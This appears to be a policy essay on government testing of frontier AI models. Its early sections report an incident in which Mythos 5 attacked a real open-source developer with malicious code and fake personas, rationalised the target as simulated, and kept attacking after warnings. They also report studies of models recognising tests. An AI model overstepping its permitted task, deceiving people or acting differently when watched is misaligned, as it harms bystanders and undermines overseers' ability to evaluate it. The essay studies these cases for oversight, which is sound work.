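A good result in one test of behaviour may not carry over to another. In April, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on whether models would continue sabotaging AI safety research once the sabotage had begun. Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. But in Anthropic's exercise, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the company was part of the task because it had the same name as the fictional target. AISI had warned that its tests covered only a limited range of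 misbehaviour.

The Opus 4.6 incident took place in January 2026, the month before Anthropic released the model, and Anthropic did not discover it until August. Evidence of the problem therefore existed before the release, but nobody had noticed it.

The American framework might not have caught this behaviour either. According to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), the framework's tests measure whether a model can carry out cyber-attacks. They may not measure whether a model would attack somebody outside its task.

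Anthropic's own tests before release also missed the problem. In its system card, Anthropic described Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's. In September, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution. It maintained that the faults were more severe versions of ones it already knew about.

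Short tests may be especially likely to miss such faults. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, longer than many pre-launch tests could allow for each attempt. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour appeared only in later, monitored use inside Anthropic. The institute recommended relying more on gradual release and continued monitoring.

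### The July 2026 incident at UK AISI

Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had both been through government testing and were already in use when they misbehaved at UK AISI. Staff were using seven models to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. They allowed open internet access and switched off the developers' filters to measure what a capable attacker could do.

On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. They later found unauthorised actions in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs and one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs.

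In the worst case, Mythos 5 failed to solve the exercise by permitted means, so it targeted an open-source project run by a developer who had nothing to do with the test. It proposed a change containing malicious code and invented several people to press the developer to accept it. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, but Mythos 5 kept trying until it reached its text limit. The project never accepted the code.

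UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects outside the test. It also acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because people were alert and not because of a technical barrier.

UK AISI accepted part of the blame. Some of its prompts mistakenly prohibited using the network needed for the solution, so the task seemed impossible without breaking a rule. But Mythos 5 also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It had reason to reconsider, because a week before the incident it had reported cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

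UK AISI described this as exactly the kind of behaviour it exists to uncover. That is partly fair, since its staff found the behaviour, disclosed it within a week and warned the people affected. But they found it by accident while trying to measure ability, seven weeks after Anthropic released the model.

### How UK AISI repeated the incident

On 23 October, UK AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of what Mythos 5 had done. In its written reasoning, the model had often claimed that the developer was a simulated character in the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues, who work at UK AISI, tested whether this explained the attack:

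1. They took the summary of earlier work that the model was using just before it submitted the malicious code, and replaced misleading words such as "persona".
2. They added up to 16 statements indicating that the developer was a real person and that the internet was real.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another AI system simulated the responses of websites, so nothing reached the real internet.
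4. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the task allowed it.

With about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. With all 16 statements, it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

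This is strong evidence that it was not an honest mistake. The experiment was a hard test in one respect, because the model started with an attack already under way. The researchers also noted that such instructions would normally come from the user or operator, not from a summary.

The model's arguments that the developer was simulated were often poor. It treated the developer's use of AI coding tools as a sign that the developer was a planted character. In 12% of its answers, it cited the date, 2026, as evidence that its environment was artificial. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the developer was simulated, a conclusion that would have allowed the attack to continue. The researchers called this "motivated reasoning".

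The researchers then gave eight models 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for not going ahead in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Not allowed or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Not allowed or harmful |
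| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Not allowed or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Not allowed or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Not allowed or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's score is less reassuring than it looks, because the model might have gone further if an attack had been easier. Opus 4.8's score may be too low, because most of its runs ended early when it ran out of space for text. Even so, 60% and 8% are very different results for two models whose behaviour Anthropic had called roughly comparable.

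### Where Anthropic's analysis differs

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the nine Mythos 5 runs with unauthorised actions. According to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026), Anthropic considered the behaviour severe. Anthropic agreed with UK AISI that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested and that newer models did much better.

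The two organisations suggest different explanations. XenoSpectrum reported that Anthropic thought better alignment training might have contributed, whereas UK AISI could not rule out that the newer models had recognised the test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Anthropic has some evidence for its view, because adding alignment training reduced biased reasoning in a test it had kept out of training. Both explanations may be partly right, but if test recognition is the main one, a model could pass a government test and still misbehave after release.

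The size of the improvement also depends on the test. When Anthropic simulated its own Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, while the rate of attempted deliveries in UK AISI's exercises was 0.3%. The two tests used different scenarios and counted different actions, but a tester who used only one would have reached a very different view of the model from a tester who used only the other.

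UK AISI suspects that the biased reasoning arose because training favoured reasoning that helped the model finish tasks, whether or not the reasoning was sound. Anthropic examined its training records and found no single cause. Biased reasoning did not become more common during training, which is evidence against UK AISI's theory, but UK AISI lacked the detailed training information it would need to check.

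METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed to examine both sets of incidents. Outside review is valuable partly because a developer's first account may be unreliable on its own. In July, Anthropic described its own incidents as closer to operational failures, but by September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and reckless.

### Changes to testing

UK AISI no longer gives models open internet access by default in its hacking tests. Staff must now justify access, and the institute is adding monitoring that can block forbidden actions during a run. It is also adding checks that each exercise has a permitted solution.

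Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and had resumed them by the end of August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to use a sealed environment, check it by having the model try to escape under close supervision, and state clearly which targets are allowed. It also asked them to monitor the model's reasoning and actions throughout each run.

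These precautions are sensible, but they also give a developer more influence over how outsiders test its models. Sealed tests can also give less reliable results, because a model may behave differently if it detects that its environment is simulated.

GPT-6 Astra is an example of this problem. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the institute tested the model for unauthorised attacks before release, using only simulated websites and targets. This time the behaviour was within the scope of a government test, but Järviniemi and colleagues later found that in 89% of runs Astra had described the results it received as fabricated.

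### The cost of delays and late access

UK AISI lost about nine weeks of its most dangerous hacking tests because of the incident. The public also waited about two weeks for GPT-5.6 and almost three weeks for Fable 5 to return, but no published test finding caused either delay.

Defenders abroad faced longer waits. Anthropic promised ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos in early June. ENISA received Mythos 5 about three months later, according to Tweakers' *Europese cyberwaakhond kan Mythos 5 na maanden vertraging testen*. The American export controls account for less than three weeks of that delay, and there is no public explanation for the two months after they ended. By contrast, ENISA received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its launch.

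UK AISI found that open models caught up with earlier models in four to seven months. If they catch up with Mythos 5 as quickly, the three-month delay would have used up roughly 40% to 75% of ENISA's head start over attackers using open models.

### Flaws patched during restricted access

Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview, apparently its own decision, gave the partners in Project Glasswing a nine-week head start in repairing their software.

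The best measure of the benefit would be the number of flaws that partners found with the model and fixed before attackers could exploit them. Counting every flaw found would overstate the benefit, because a flaw stays open until someone writes a patch and users install it. Partners would also have found some of these flaws with older models, just as weaker models could repeat Amazon's results with Fable 5.

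But even a small number of patches could justify a delay of several weeks if they fixed serious flaws in widely used software. The benefit would then reach millions of people who never had access to the model. Organisations outside the programme would still be at a disadvantage, because they could not use the model to check their own software.

### Why outcomes are hard to attribute

If government testing prevents an attack, there may be nothing to observe. For example, if UK AISI finds a jailbreak and OpenAI blocks it, a criminal's later attempt to use it would fail like any other blocked request, and nobody could tell what would have happened without the test.

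Incidents are easier to count, but the number depends on how thoroughly a company searches. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of its four incidents. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. A company that searched less might report fewer incidents and wrongly appear safer.

There are also too few frontier models for a reliable comparison between tested and untested ones. Governments have most reason to test the most capable models, and those models may cause more incidents even if testing helps. Safeguards, users and threats change between releases. If a model comes out with stronger filters and fewer approved customers just as attackers get better tools, a change in the number of attacks could have several causes.

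Simply comparing models that had early government testing with models that did not can be misleading. UK AISI had early access to Mythos 5 but not to Mythos 5.1, yet Mythos 5.1 behaved far better in the institute's later simulations. The lack of early testing did not cause this improvement. Anthropic had changed the training in the meantime, and Mythos 5.1 was also better at recognising tests.

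## Arguments over whether voluntary testing can bind a developer

Because incidents are hard to trace to testing or the lack of it, much of the debate about voluntary testing relies on arguments about incentives and law. No published agreement in the United States or Britain obliges a developer to act on what testers find. A developer may still act if ignoring a finding would hurt it more than fixing the problem would.

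### Why a developer might act on a finding

A test finding may be enough to make a developer act, even without a binding agreement. No company wants its product to help a criminal break into a bank, and government testers may notice flaws that the company's own staff missed. OpenAI had no known duty to fix the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, but it fixed them within a business day. That repair was probably easy, though, and a company would find it much harder to accept a month's delay.

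Dario Amodei thinks reputation has a strong effect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies then became much more interested in the same practices. But this only works for practices that outsiders can see, so recruits and customers cannot punish a company for ignoring a secret test result.

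Liability could also give developers a reason to act. David Sacks argued in September that product liability, not an approval system, should discipline AI companies, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. A test report strengthens this pressure, because a company that released a model despite a written warning would struggle to convince a court that it had been careful. But this also gives companies a reason to avoid voluntary tests, which could put evidence of a danger in their files. Liability is also limited because paying damages after a catastrophe does not undo it, as Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

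The government is also a customer, so officials can reward or punish a company through what they buy. Its decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk showed how much a developer can lose in a dispute with it, though that dispute was about military uses of AI. Officials can use the same pressure for any purpose, so it does not specifically encourage companies to fix the problems testers find.

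Companies may have commercial reasons to join a voluntary scheme. According to Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026), the leading developers can help write the rules, gain the status of government partners and protect their position against smaller competitors. But a company could get all these benefits and still ignore a test finding.

Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998) models how the threat of regulation affects polluters. In the model, a company accepts a voluntary agreement if it costs less than the expected cost of a law. By the same reasoning, a developer facing a 10% chance of a testing law that would cost it $200 million should accept voluntary measures that cost up to $20 million. If the law were less likely to pass or less costly, the developer would agree to less.

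By this reasoning, American developers have little to fear from new federal law for now. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said in September that safety was the companies' responsibility (Saunders, 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the White House's terms to the companies that month as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but a bill must also survive a presidential veto (Londoño, 2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*). Developers have more reason to fear the administration's existing powers, such as export controls.

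### How competition changes the decision

A simple example shows why a developer might launch with a flaw it would prefer to fix. Suppose that testers find a similar flaw in the models of two rival companies just before launch. The numbers are invented:

- Waiting to fix the flaw costs a company $10 million.
- Launching with the flaw carries a 5% chance of an incident that costs the company $400 million, an expected cost of $20 million.
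- If only one company launches, it takes $30 million of business from the other.

The table shows one company's expected gain or loss.

| | Rival waits | Rival launches |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | −$10 million | −$40 million |
| Company launches | +$10 million | −$20 million |

The company is $20 million better off launching, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both launch and lose $20 million each, although they would have lost only $10 million each if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

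If testers showed that the chance of an incident was really 15%, launching would have an expected cost of $60 million, and that information alone would be enough to make both companies wait. Publishing the finding would also work if a company that launched anyway lost more than $20 million in sales. A 10% chance of a government order costing the company $250 million would work too.

The example leaves out the cost to the public. If an incident would do $2 billion of damage to the public, launching has an expected public cost of $100 million, far more than the $10 million each company would spend on waiting. A company that bears only part of the damage may make a decision that is commercially sensible but bad for the public. Amodei accepts that competition can drive standards down but thinks that competition over safety can counteract this. In the example, he would be right only if customers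 and recruits cared enough about safety to offset the $20 million advantage of launching.

### The case for keeping testing voluntary

Governments can set up voluntary testing quickly. The American institute signed its first agreements in August 2024, while Congress still has not passed a law on testing frontier models. Officials can also change an agreement when the technology changes, whereas an outdated definition in a statute may last for years. Khan cites a 2022 American law on reporting cyber-attacks, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later.

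Voluntary testing can also build trust. OpenAI, for example, gave British testers inside information that helped them find weaknesses. A company under a legal duty might hand over only what its lawyers thought the law required. In return, the government can bring secret knowledge about weapons and foreign hackers, which it might be reluctant to use if the results could end up in open court.

But compulsion does not always prevent close cooperation. In *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, Parekh (2026) reports that Amodei's November plan proposes giving outside evaluators access like that of employees, modelled on bank supervision. Parekh, who spent two decades at Goldman Sachs, found this the most familiar part of the plan because American bank supervisors already work on site. Banks cannot refuse these supervisors but still deal with them every day.

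The main objection to a voluntary system is that it cannot bind "the developer who would rather not be bound", as Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) puts it. One reply is that the leading American developers already take part, and an American law would have little power over a Chinese company that publishes its weights abroad. This is true, but a developer that cooperates now can soon stop. Anthropic gave UK AISI early access to Mythos 5 but withheld Mythos 5.1 three months later, and the institute had no legal means of getting it.

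### The charge of de facto licensing

Critics from different political camps argue that American testing is no longer really voluntary. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued this when the president signed Executive Order 14409. By 26 June, when OpenAI limited GPT-5.6, he thought events had proved him right. He wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval.

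*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Conner, Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that the export controls on Anthropic, the limits on GPT-5.6 and the secret framework together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, so it had reason to treat a government request as an order. Sam Altman wrote that the limited preview came "instead of the open access launch we were planning on". If that was the plan, the request delayed general access by 13 days.

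Conner, whose think tank is progressive, worries most about favouritism. He writes that without published criteria, the administration could give the Republican Party early access to a model before an election and deny it to the Democrats. The case is hypothetical, but the public would have no reliable way to find out if it happened.

The libertarian Cato Institute opposes licensing in principle but thinks the present arrangement may be worse. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, argues that a formal system would at least have published reasons, limits set by Congress and a way to appeal. He also concludes that companies that avoid the tests will probably face retaliation. The Fable 5 case does not quite support this, because Anthropic had let government testers examine the model for weeks and got into trouble only after refusing officials' request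 to withdraw it. This is more worrying for developers than Londoño's conclusion, since taking part in testing did not protect Anthropic.

The administration answers that the framework is voluntary and the danger was real. The order rules out a mandatory licence, and a White House official said in July that companies alone decide when to release their models. Officials had seen Mythos Preview take over a simulated company network, so they had good reason to worry about foreign spies using a similar model. Even Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

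A real threat would justify acting in an emergency, but not keeping the rules secret afterwards. The critics are right that OpenAI behaved in June as if it needed permission, but it is less clear that this became a lasting system. Most major launches that autumn went ahead without any known government restriction, either because officials had stopped intervening or because companies had quietly satisfied them beforehand.

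### Do export controls cover a hosted model?

A company that sends a model's weights to a foreign customer is clearly exporting something. It is less clear that a company exports anything when a foreigner types a question into a model running on American computers, because the weights stay where they are and the user receives only an answer.

Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, cites the lawyers Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, who argued before the Fable dispute that export rules fit AI chatbots badly. The rules were designed for "discrete transfers of static information between known parties", they wrote, while a chatbot produces unlimited new answers for users who may be anonymous. The Commerce Department advised in 2009 that a company providing remote computing power is supplying a service that the export rules do not cover. The government could reply that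 some answers contain controlled technical information, but that would better justify blocking those answers than blocking the whole model.

No court is known to have ruled on the question, and the department withdrew the controls after 18 days. A company that challenged a similar order would have a difficult case because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the usual law on court review of government agencies. The company would probably have to argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

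Frazier's broader complaint is about fairness. He argues that companies should be able to learn the rules in advance and that the government should treat similar models alike. Other developers offered models with advanced hacking skills in June but received no such letters.

### Can a request be coercion?

American courts have long recognised that an official can coerce someone without giving a formal order. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had no power to ban books, but it sent distributors lists of objectionable titles and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Court confirmed that officials may try to persuade private companies but may not threaten them in order to suppress speech.

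Courts decide whether a government request is coercive by looking at its wording, the official's power over the recipient, whether the recipient felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned consequences. The recent order against Anthropic would help OpenAI argue that it was coerced over GPT-5.6, but no explicit threat has become public, and OpenAI described its dealings with officials as cooperation.

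These precedents protect speech, so a developer would first have to show that limiting access to a model limits speech. It would also have to be willing to sue, and a company that expects to launch in two weeks and wants good relations with the government has little reason to start a case that could last for years. The courts may therefore never decide whether such requests are lawful.

### What a lawful licensing system would need

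The June order could not have created a compulsory licence, because it did not rely on a statute that gives the government that power. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* predicts that courts would have immediately blocked any attempt to create one. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also conclude that Congress would have to pass a law, citing the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance.

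The First Amendment's protection of free speech is a further obstacle. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to export his encryption software. A district court treated the software as speech, but an appeals court did not extend that treatment to object code, the version that only a machine reads. Mark and Scher think a model's weights resemble object code and probably lack protection, while training algorithms that engineers write and discuss probably have it. A model's answers may also count as the speech of the person using it.

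Courts have not settled these questions. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, therefore recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections whether or not weights turn out to be speech. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that licensed films, is a useful precedent. The Supreme Court required the board to decide quickly and to justify any refusal, and it required a prompt ruling by a court. The same rules for AI would set a deadline for the government's decision and let developers appeal a refusal in court.

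Mark and Scher warn that rulemaking may also be too slow for AI, because American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and explain their final choice. If an agency skipped these steps to save time, courts would be more likely to strike down its rules.

### Proposals for stronger testing

The main proposals differ over whether anyone should be able to stop a release.

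| Proposal | Is testing compulsory? | Who could stop a release? | Limits on officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists, October 2026 | No, it builds on the voluntary order | Nobody | Outside assessors and published criteria for trusted partners |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Yes, by CAISI | Nobody | A fixed deadline, after which the developer may release |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Yes, at first mainly by independent evaluators | A government agency, in one version only through a court | Listed grounds, equal treatment and fast court review |
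| Amodei, November 2026 | Yes, by agencies or licensed outsiders | The government, which could also block training | A defined administrative process |

Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes the smallest changes. Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. She wants the assessors to be federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. She also wants NIST to publish the criteria for trusted partners. These changes would make the process fairer, but a developer could still choose not to take part.

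OpenAI's proposal would make a CAISI test compulsory for the most capable models before public release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response, which would make it harder to ignore a serious warning quietly. But CAISI could only recommend changes, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could launch without penalty. Khan thinks the soundness of the design depends mainly on this deadline, because the requirement would have the least effect when CAISI was busiest. She suggests a limited extension instead.

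Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would make it a violation if an independent evaluator did not have enough time or access, and an agency could then seek a fine or a ban on further releases. To prevent abuse, the agency could act only on listed violations, not on its own view of the risk. Under one option, the agency would have to go to court for every penalty, with a faster route for imminent dangers.

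Amodei's November plan goes further. According to Parekh, it would let a government agency block the training of a model as well as its release, and hold back models whose abilities had outgrown their safeguards. Parekh calls this close to "a license to train". An essay published the same day by OpenAI's leaders also called for limits on AI capabilities, but did not propose that a government enforce them.

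Congress is considering several bills. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have drafted the Great American AI Act, which Khan estimates would mean about $100 million a year for CAISI. Conner describes the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to address some of the problems he raises. He wants any law that lets a president restrict a model to require disclosure and court review, and perhaps to let Congress overrule the decision.

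### The objection of regulatory capture

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", which happens when companies shape rules to their own advantage. A large developer can afford lawyers and months of testing that might put a smaller competitor out of business.

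In October, Sacks had made a more specific complaint about a bill that he said Anthropic had written. He expected its threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations to cover most of Silicon Valley eventually, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). This would be a serious fault, because small companies will train larger models as computing gets cheaper. Anthropic's June framework largely avoids the problem by covering only developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on research. A start-up below both limits would be exempt, however large its model. Whether Sacks is right about the bill depends on whether it contains a similar test.

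Capture can also happen through the tests. Khan warns that companies could shape a neutral law by helping to design the benchmarks used to decide which models count as dangerous. Some supporters of regulation share the concern, including Noah (2026), who argues in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* against letting Anthropic and OpenAI design the rules.

This is a good reason to be careful with a new law but a poor defence of the present system, because only the largest companies have seen the voluntary framework. A public rule can also favour large companies, but their competitors can at least read it, object to it and challenge it in court.

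### How well the comparison with drug approval works

Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, suggested in the spring that the government could vet AI models "just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new medicine before a company can sell it. Amodei has also compared AI testing with the testing of cars, aircraft and drugs, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

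AI developers are like drug companies in some ways. Both know more about their products than their customers do, and both lose money when they delay a release. A mistake by either can also hurt many people before anyone notices. These are good reasons not to let the seller alone decide whether a product is ready for release.

A drug is a fixed compound, while a model's behaviour depends on its instructions, its tools and later training. A drug trial measures what happens to patients who take the drug as directed. But the worst dangers of AI come from deliberate misuse or from a model acting on its own, and a trial with ordinary users would reveal little about either.

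*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues more narrowly that hacking ability is objective enough for a legal threshold because a model either exploits a flaw or does not. That is true of a single attempt, but testers got different success rates for GPT-5.5 on the same simulated network, and a more skilful set-up can raise a score. A threshold would therefore have to specify the tools, number of attempts and computing budget as well as the passing score.

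The biggest difference between reviewing drugs and reviewing AI models is time. The FDA aims to decide on a standard new drug about ten months after accepting the application, while OpenAI released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra in less than five months. A ten-month review would leave the public using models several generations old and keep better tools from people who defend computer systems.

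The American drug law of 1938 is a more helpful comparison. It let a company sell a new drug if officials had not objected within a set period, normally 60 days. Congress ended this automatic approval in 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. OpenAI's proposal resembles the 1938 law, but CAISI would have even less power than the FDA had then, because it could not refuse approval within the deadline.

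Aircraft certification may be a better model for frequent updates. Regulators approve an aircraft's design once and then review major changes to it. An AI regulator could likewise fully test a new model and run shorter tests on later versions, unless an update greatly increased the model's abilities or weakened its safeguards.

### Disagreements about facts and about power

Better evidence could settle some of these arguments.

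| Disputed question | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| Do developers act on serious findings when nobody makes them? | A full list of findings and responses, which an auditor could check in private |
| Did officials threaten OpenAI over GPT-5.6? | Letters, messages and sworn testimony |
| Would compulsory tests delay releases by days or by months? | The dates on which past tests began and ended |
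| Do companies share less when the law requires access? | A comparison of what the EU and UK AISI receive for the same models |
| Would a threshold catch start-ups? | A count of the companies above it now and in later years |

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Sacks told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026), and he wants companies to stay in charge. Amodei would give an agency the final decision. Conner would accept a temporary power for the president if courts and perhaps Congress could overrule it. Londoño fears that any agency with a veto would punish companies for political reasons.

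People in this debate disagree partly about how dangerous AI is, which evidence can address, and partly about whose mistakes they fear more. Suppose testers reach their deadline with a worrying sign but need two more weeks to be sure. Past tests could show how often such signs turn out to be real, but not whether the public should bear the risk of a launch or the company should accept a delay.
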